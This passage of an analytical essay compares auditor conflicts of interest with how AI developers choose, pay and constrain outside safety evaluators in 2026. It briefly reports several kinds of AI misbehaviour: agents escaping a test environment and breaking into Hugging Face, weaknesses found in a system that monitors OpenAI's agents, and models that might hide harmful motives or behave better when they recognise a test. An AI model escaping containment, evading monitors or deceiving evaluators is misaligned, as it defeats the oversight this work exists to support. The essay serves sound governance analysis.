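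That is evidence against the view that a bigger fee always buys a more favorable opinion. But the company under review chose and paid every auditor in the sample. If that arrangement makes all auditors somewhat lenient, comparing those with large and small fees will not reveal it.

### Reputation and liability

A reviewer caught approving bad products may lose future clients, so concern for reputation can discourage leniency, but only if clients want an honest report. A bank that demands an audit before lending gives a company some reason to hire a respected auditor. The Gujarat plants mainly needed a document to file with the regulator, and could benefit from an auditor known for finding no problems.

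Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence from a companion study that even there, auditors with a record of accuracy could charge more. They also expect reputation to matter more where a few large firms share the market, although they note that recent American experience shows reputation is not enough without regulation. Short and colleagues cite research that found inspectors more lenient when they had more competitors, presumably because an unhappy client could more easily go elsewhere.

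The experiment with former Arthur Andersen staff also gives reason to doubt that fear for one's reputation keeps reviewers impartial. These auditors had seen firsthand what a scandal does to a firm, and several said they feared that their old employer's fate would reflect badly on them. Yet they were more lenient when they imagined working for the company under review. Such fear probably does more to prevent deliberate leniency than unintended leniency, because people do not guard against a bias they do not think they have.

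Evidence suggests that legal liability has some effect on whether auditors warn that a company may fail. In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to sue companies and their auditors. In *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (2001), Geiger and Raghunandan studied companies that later went bankrupt and found that auditors were less likely to have warned of possible failure after the law changed. This fits the idea that auditors give fewer warnings when they have less to fear from lawsuits, but the late 1990s were also a boom, when auditors may have been sincerely more optimistic.

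Whom a reviewer expects to answer to may matter just as much. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm. A firm could therefore ask a partner who never deals with the client to review the work, although that partner's income may still depend on keeping the client.

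### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Courts rely heavily on disclosure because it is the easiest remedy, but it can make advice worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked people to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. Advisers, who could examine the jars more closely, sent each estimator a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed high. When advisers were paid for high guesses, the researchers told only some of the estimators about the incentive.

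In the experiment, advisers with an incentive to exaggerate did so, and they exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the incentive. The estimators discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough, so disclosure left them worse off and the advisers better off. Suppose a jar holds $15 and an adviser with a hidden interest suggests $20. An estimator who trusts that advice completely is off by $5. If disclosure leads the adviser to suggest $24 and the estimator to take off only $2, the estimator guesses $22 and is off by $7.

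Cain's doctoral dissertation examines these shortcomings and the settings that lessen or worsen them. One explanation is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning, and may also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. Another, from Ethical Systems' research summary *Conflicts of Interest*, is that people find it hard to undo the influence of a number they have already heard, even when they know it is unreliable.

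A game with coins leaves out much of what restrains professionals, including licences, lawsuits and repeat clients. The effect also depends on what the recipient can do with the information. A company that can replace an arbitrator doesn't have to work out how biased the arbitrator might be, but an investor reading an audit report has to guess how much to discount it, which the estimators did badly.

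Disclosure can also help if it leads people to avoid conflicts of interest. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein tested this in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) by letting advisers choose whether to take on a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, apparently because they wanted to be able to say they had none. A company's auditor does not have that choice where laws or market norms call for the company to pay for its own audit.

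## How AI developers choose their outside safety evaluators

Most auditors need their clients' fees, but a safety evaluator with enough donations can refuse such fees. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no payment from the developers it assesses. But it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, and the developer also decides how long that access lasts and, to varying degrees, what METR may publish.

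These terms became a public issue in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Gyges (2026) quotes Amodei's pledge in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*.

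### The White House accord

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it describes four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside reviewer that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary, although it says the measures may eventually belong in law.

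The accord describes the outside reviewer as "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not say who should choose it, so each company chooses its own. CNBC (2026) lists funding, access and reporting among the other questions left open. A company could probably satisfy the wording by paying a firm that it can replace at will and giving that firm access to one model for one week. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but this means that the companies under review write the rules for their reviewers.

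### Short tests and approved reports

Before these promises, outside evaluators mostly tested models in the days before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them.

Developers often give outside evaluators very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. SecureBio reduced the scope of the assessment, then received only four days. Under the standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. The developer decides when a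 test starts, and a rushed test gives evaluators less chance of finding a fault, even though it isn't designed to favour the developer.

Developers could often approve the text as well. In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. In a footnote, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information, not conclusions about risk. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

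An informal understanding lasts only as long as the developer wants it to, and an alarming result is the most likely reason to abandon it. METR's footnote let readers take this into account. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, and that METR approved the final text.

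OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Reuters reports that OpenAI redacted non-public information, and that the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said these edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

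The investigators also said they had not wanted to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Their motive was public-spirited, since a harsh report that ended such invitations might leave the public knowing less. But it encourages leniency, just as an auditor's hope of keeping a client does.

OpenAI had even more control over a second project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Both worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier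 evaluations, the researchers were not free to disclose the redactions. The terms did not prevent an unfavourable result from coming out, since the researchers published that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

### The negotiations over publication

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the companies discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

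Such a ban would protect secrets, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on one developer. Losing a developer's business would hurt an evaluator with five clients much less than an evaluator with only one.

Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

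The report relies on anonymous sources, but the replies do not fully contradict it. Anthropic did not deny that the description fitted some of its discussions, and it confirmed that it would approve new evaluators' reports. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Reuters saw a contract of the kind developers already use, which bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The contract's effect depends largely on what counts as confidential. Details of how a company trained a model, for example, may be valuable to a competitor and also essential for judging whether the model is safe.

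### Anthropic's three levels of access

A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
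- At the second level, they receive more information and may publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
- At the third level, they also have employee-like access. Only METR has reached it.

Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend). The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share details of it when the need is great enough.

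Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. METR's embedded staff work separately from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

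A developer with the right to redact can remove much of an evaluator's evidence even when the evaluator is free to state its conclusions, as an earlier METR project at Anthropic shows. From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that some capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was free to say so, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

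Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. His argument is reasonable, but the safety and commercial reasons support the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell how much each mattered. Readers of a heavily redacted report have to trust the evaluator's judgment, so it matters more to them who chose the evaluator.

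Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

### Accenture, a paid evaluator with other business

Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in mid-September, before METR's team started. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It is to attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

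Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work. CNBC quotes Anthropic's explanation that the work is urgent and that "there is also no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. A pooled fund would make the evaluator's fee depend less on whether the developer is satisfied, but the developer would still choose the evaluator unless the fund's managers did.

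Anthropic and Accenture also have a business partnership, announced in December 2025, that includes a joint business group, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. When NPR asked Accenture about the potential conflict of interest, the firm pointed to press releases that did not address it, and Anthropic did not respond.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company under review and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a very large firm with many clients, so it may well meet these criteria. But a report that Claude is unsafe would make Claude harder to sell to Accenture's clients, and a test of dependence does not detect this interest in a favourable finding.

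When Anthropic announced the partnership, it planned to give Accenture employee-like access too. A month later, the details of Accenture's access and reporting were still under discussion, and Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the announcements at length. OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. The terms differ considerably between the four agreements.

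Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people using them, has the most detailed published agreement. Six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess.

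OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can also redact Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because it dislikes a finding. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These promises are useful, but outsiders could not easily tell if OpenAI broke them, because almost any evidence about an unreleased model could count as confidential for some other reason.

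Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the system's logs or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If the logs are unavailable and OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused a formal confirmation and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip or an honest mistake as fact. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report, although readers will learn that it refused to confirm something.

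METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. They have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

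Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It has access to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The two organisations intend to continue for about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would get broader access, along with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

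Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by the technology site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests its owners value their independence, but they may reasonably wonder whether OpenAI will make another offer.

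OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements plausibly meet the accord's loose wording, but it is harder to argue that they meet the promise Altman made in September.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes both OpenAI and one of its critics, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. Von Arx objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak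 to employees not yet on the approved list and can request statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and dictates different terms to each. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Different terms can be sensible, since a specialist in interpretability needs different data from a group that checks alignment tests. But dividing the work leaves gaps. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

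The critics are right that the agreements fall short of the September promise. Employees do not normally need approval for each colleague they talk to or lose their access after six weeks. METR's position at Anthropic also shows that a developer can offer much more. In OpenAI's favour, these are first agreements with credible organisations, no law required them, and the company has said it wants to go further. Mowshowitz thinks the promise remains unmet but is glad the assessments are happening.

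### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A few weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC, OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

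Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni said that in his last week he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. After the November announcement, Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

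The public evidence does not settle which account is right, and the accounts overlap. An employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission may help the evaluator and break a confidentiality rule with the same act. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules said and how OpenAI treated similar breaches that did not involve evaluators.

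The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He has a stake in the dispute, but staff who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in this way would have good reason to be cautious. An evaluator often learns what to look for from the people who built the system, so if those people are afraid to talk, it can lose useful access even if its contract stays the same.

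### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI signed the same accord, but less is public about their use of outside evaluators. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot that METR ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. The participants gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It does not list xAI as a participant.

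Meta also let Apollo Research test its Muse Spark model for sabotage, deception and similar behaviour, in an assessment dated May 2026 on Apollo's *Scheming research* page. Google has worked on keeping an evaluator's tests secret from the developer. In a post quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), three Google DeepMind researchers describe a setup in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This stops a developer from training its model to pass a particular test, but the developer can still choose who writes the test.

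Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly supported Amodei's September proposal. Coverage of the October and November agreements does not mention an embedded team at xAI, Google or Meta.

### The terms compared

The developer selected the evaluator in every arrangement at Anthropic and OpenAI. The table compares the other five powers.

| Arrangement | Payment | Length and renewal | Scope | Access | Publication |
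|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No fee | Ongoing; Anthropic can end it | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, with three exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Not announced | Attacks on models, alignment tests, safeguards | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
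| Apollo at OpenAI | Not announced | Four months | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models and data; approved staff | Two reports; redactions allowed; attestation rule for staff conversations |
| METR at OpenAI | No fee | Length not announced; second assessment possible | One large training run | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
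| Transluce at OpenAI | Not announced | Six weeks; about eight more intended | OpenAI's alignment tests | Approved models, documents and staff | Nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Not announced | Monitoring and debugging of training | "Deep access", not defined further | Mainly for OpenAI's staff; some findings public |

METR's two arrangements differ, even though it takes no fee in either. Its freedom depends mostly on the terms each developer will accept. Evaluators have little bargaining power because they need access to a particular model, which only its developer can give. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms".

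### METR's funding and ties

METR appears in many of these arrangements, so its own funding is relevant. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR is funded by individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and takes no money from AI companies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, though money promised and money received are not quite comparable. It had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

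Developers give METR free use of their models, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR uses this access for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR has disclosed that free computing and access to non-public models give it a reason to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Its donors could replace the computing if a developer withdrew it, but they could not buy access to an unreleased model.

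METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some employees of AI developers. In one evaluation, it disclosed that some of the people directly involved had close personal relationships with AI company staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias".

Clubic reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence from Anthropic because both have links to the AI safety movement. Another critic, Gyges, argues that METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the rules for financial auditors applied, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under review would normally count as conflicted. METR does not specify in its disclosures which relationships its embedded staff have or with whom, so it is hard to judge how many of them would count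 as conflicted under those rules.

Some of these ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met developers' staff during their careers. This better explains why evaluators have former colleagues at developers than why they have current close relationships there. An evaluator can often deal with those relationships by assigning someone else to the project.

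### What AEF-1 and the open letter ask for

Evaluators have tried to set conditions for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has written a standard called AEF-1, which sets out minimum operating conditions for an assessment. SecureBio, which helped to write it, explains how it applies each part:

- **Access:** It asks for models as close as possible to the version the developer will release, and for versions without safety filters. It discloses what it received and says if this was not enough.
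- **Conflicts of interest:** It may ask a developer to cover the costs of an assessment, but never accepts funding that depends on the results. It discloses any funding and other potential conflicts.
- **Autonomy:** It decides on the methods, analysis and wording of its public report. The developer sees the report in advance and can identify confidential business information.
- **Methods and results:** It publishes enough detail about its tests, the model and the time available for readers to interpret the results.
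- **Redaction:** It can withhold dangerous information or protected intellectual property, but a developer cannot use redactions to hide poor performance. It says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

SecureBio's disclosure about Astra shows how the standard can help. Readers learned that the assessors had only four days for work that often needs 20, so they could give the results less weight. The disclosure did not get SecureBio more time, however. Refusing to assess the model would have put more pressure on OpenAI, but it might have left that part of the assessment to a less demanding evaluator or to nobody outside the company.

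The rule on funding also does not cover an evaluator's hope of future work, which was the problem with the hearing officer in San Bernardino. SecureBio's account of the standard includes no limit on a developer's freedom to choose a different evaluator next time.

In September 2026 evaluators also published an open letter with minimum conditions for embedded work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. That protection would matter most to an evaluator who fears losing access after a critical report, but retaliation would be hard to prove because a developer can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

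According to Tom's Guide, the letter also says that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. This rule is stricter than one that only bars evaluators from depending on the developer, because a large firm can do significant business with a client without depending on it. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would probably break the rule. A fee for the assessment itself would not, so SecureBio could still ask a developer to cover its costs.

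## Whether an evaluator chosen by the developer can be impartial

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff, too many ties and no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. A more general argument applies to any evaluator that a developer chooses, however large, and does not require anyone to be dishonest:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator.
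2. The evaluator needs something from the developer in future, either paid work or access to its models and staff.
3. An unfavourable report makes the developer less likely to provide it.
4. The prospect of losing it would tempt an ordinary reviewer to resolve doubts in the developer's favour.
5. The evaluator's findings therefore deserve less trust than if someone else had appointed it.

The Supreme Court of California reasoned in much the same way about San Bernardino's hearing officer, except that she stood to gain only money.

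### Who else could choose

Developers have some reasons for choosing their own evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that developers decide when to engage them and how deeply. Anthropic adds that it can't publish everything an evaluator needs to see and let anyone check it, because some of the material would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive.

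The worry about security is reasonable, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

For these reasons, the pool of evaluators has to be small, but someone other than the developer could choose among those with the necessary skill and security. The developer could object to an evaluator that had leaked confidential information. A small pool does make it harder to shop for a lenient evaluator, since a developer with three credible candidates has less choice than a company looking for an accountant. But the developer can still favour one of the three by giving it more access than the others.

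### Whether access can tempt as a fee does

An evaluator can be funded by donations instead of fees, as METR is. The formula for the hearing officer's incentive then gives zero, because the fee is zero. If the value of future access replaces the fee in the formula, the incentive is no longer zero.

In *Ward*, the U.S. Supreme Court thought a mayor's desire to raise revenue for his village was temptation enough, even though he gained nothing personally. Access to unreleased models likewise brings no one personal income, but an evaluator without it would have much less to tell the public, and its donors and researchers might go elsewhere.

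For some people, access is probably more tempting than money. A researcher who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may care far more about being able to watch what a developer does than about a fee. That researcher can also justify a milder report more easily than an auditor can, because keeping access serves the public. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in admitted to a concern of this kind.

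SecureBio's position shows how the incentive can arise unintentionally. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, and Reuters reports that Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after its current review. Giving more access to an evaluator that has proved competent and discreet is reasonable, but SecureBio can know about the possible expansion while it is still deciding what to write, much as the hearing officer knew that the county meant to use her again. Anthropic could reduce the problem by promising to judge SecureBio only on confidentiality and technical quality.

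Access is limited as a temptation in a way that money isn't, because an evaluator that suppresses everything important to keep its access can't use that access. This should deter large concessions, but it does little to deter small ones, such as describing a problem as "worth monitoring" when the evidence supports something stronger.

### Whether criticism costs an evaluator its access

Anthropic's record is evidence against the premise that evaluators risk losing access if they publish an unfavourable report. METR published a severe review of one of the company's reports in May 2026, and in October Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

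But in that review, as in its others, METR agreed that the risk from the models was low, so Anthropic never had to choose between METR's approval and a release. Dropping METR would also have been embarrassing after Amodei named it as an example of the evaluators he wanted developers to embed. Nobody knows how a developer would treat an evaluator that called a finished and very valuable model too dangerous to release.

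The Scottish judges in *Starrs* gave the government no credit for not using its power to recall sheriffs. Anthropic deserves somewhat more credit, because it showed restraint after actually being criticized. But the evidence covers only one developer and one evaluator over about a year, when criticism did the developer fairly little harm.

### Reputation, and deciding nobody's rights

Defenders of the present system can reply that reputation is an evaluator's main asset. A developer invites METR partly because other people believe its findings, so an evaluator known for leniency would be less useful even to the developer. That gives METR more reason to be accurate than the pollution auditors in Gujarat had.

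Reputation is a good check on evaluators if their mistakes come to light. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% when it is really 10%. Nine times out of ten no catastrophe happens, and the evaluator appears to have been right. Other experts might catch the mistake by checking the evidence, but they often can't see it. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR itself admits Anthropic's redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

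An evaluator's impartiality also depends on whose approval it wants. METR's donors and many of its peers worry about AI risk, and they would probably forgive an alarmist report more readily than a complacent one. That could offset some of the pressure to favour the developer, but it could also make an evaluator too harsh, and the developer might fairly complain.

Unlike a judge who sends someone to prison, an evaluator doesn't decide anyone's rights. This is a good reason not to apply every rule about judges to evaluators, but it doesn't make a lenient report any more accurate. Evaluators' findings may also have practical consequences. Anthropic plans to have specific security and monitoring measures in place by the time its AI speeds up the company's research beyond a certain point, so an evaluator's opinion on whether it has reached that point may affect when the company acts.

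### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026 of reports in which Anthropic assessed the dangers of its own models. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work confirmation and distinguishes it from testing a model with methods the assessor has chosen. A reviewer doing confirmation can find mistakes in the developer's argument but depends on the developer for many of the facts.

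The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the reasoning.

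Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide a harmful motive during complex tasks, partly because it would have to plan the deception without writing down its reasoning. METR replied that a model might learn in training to act on a motive without writing it down, especially if training penalised it for revealing such motives. METR also thought Anthropic trusted its alignment tests too much, because the model might recognise a test and behave better during it.

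Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic fixed more issues than this drop suggests, because some of those in the final version were new.

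METR also tried to check Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it finished its review. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into the models. Anthropic reviewed the text under a confidentiality agreement and changed nothing.

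When METR announced the review, it cautioned that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Persistent questioning can expose an honest mistake, as it did with the training pressure, but it protects much less against a developer that lies consistently.

METR's next review, in March 2026, covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because it had missed some minor misbehaviour and might have missed more. METR called several of the supporting claims weak, but agreed that the risk was very low. It was more confident in that conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement is weak evidence that the decision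 to release was sound at the time.

Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and told readers to use its review of the original. This was an improvement on 2025, when METR published only its view of the final text. A reviewer that helps fix a draft and then approves the result is partly judging its own work, and readers can't see how weak the draft was.

METR's review in May was its most critical. Anthropic's report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its models were used, but METR thought the sample was too small, the options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's more basic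 objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating it completely.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. After reviewing the changes that Anthropic was expected to make, METR still found the support inadequate in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could have announced its agreement and sent its criticism privately.

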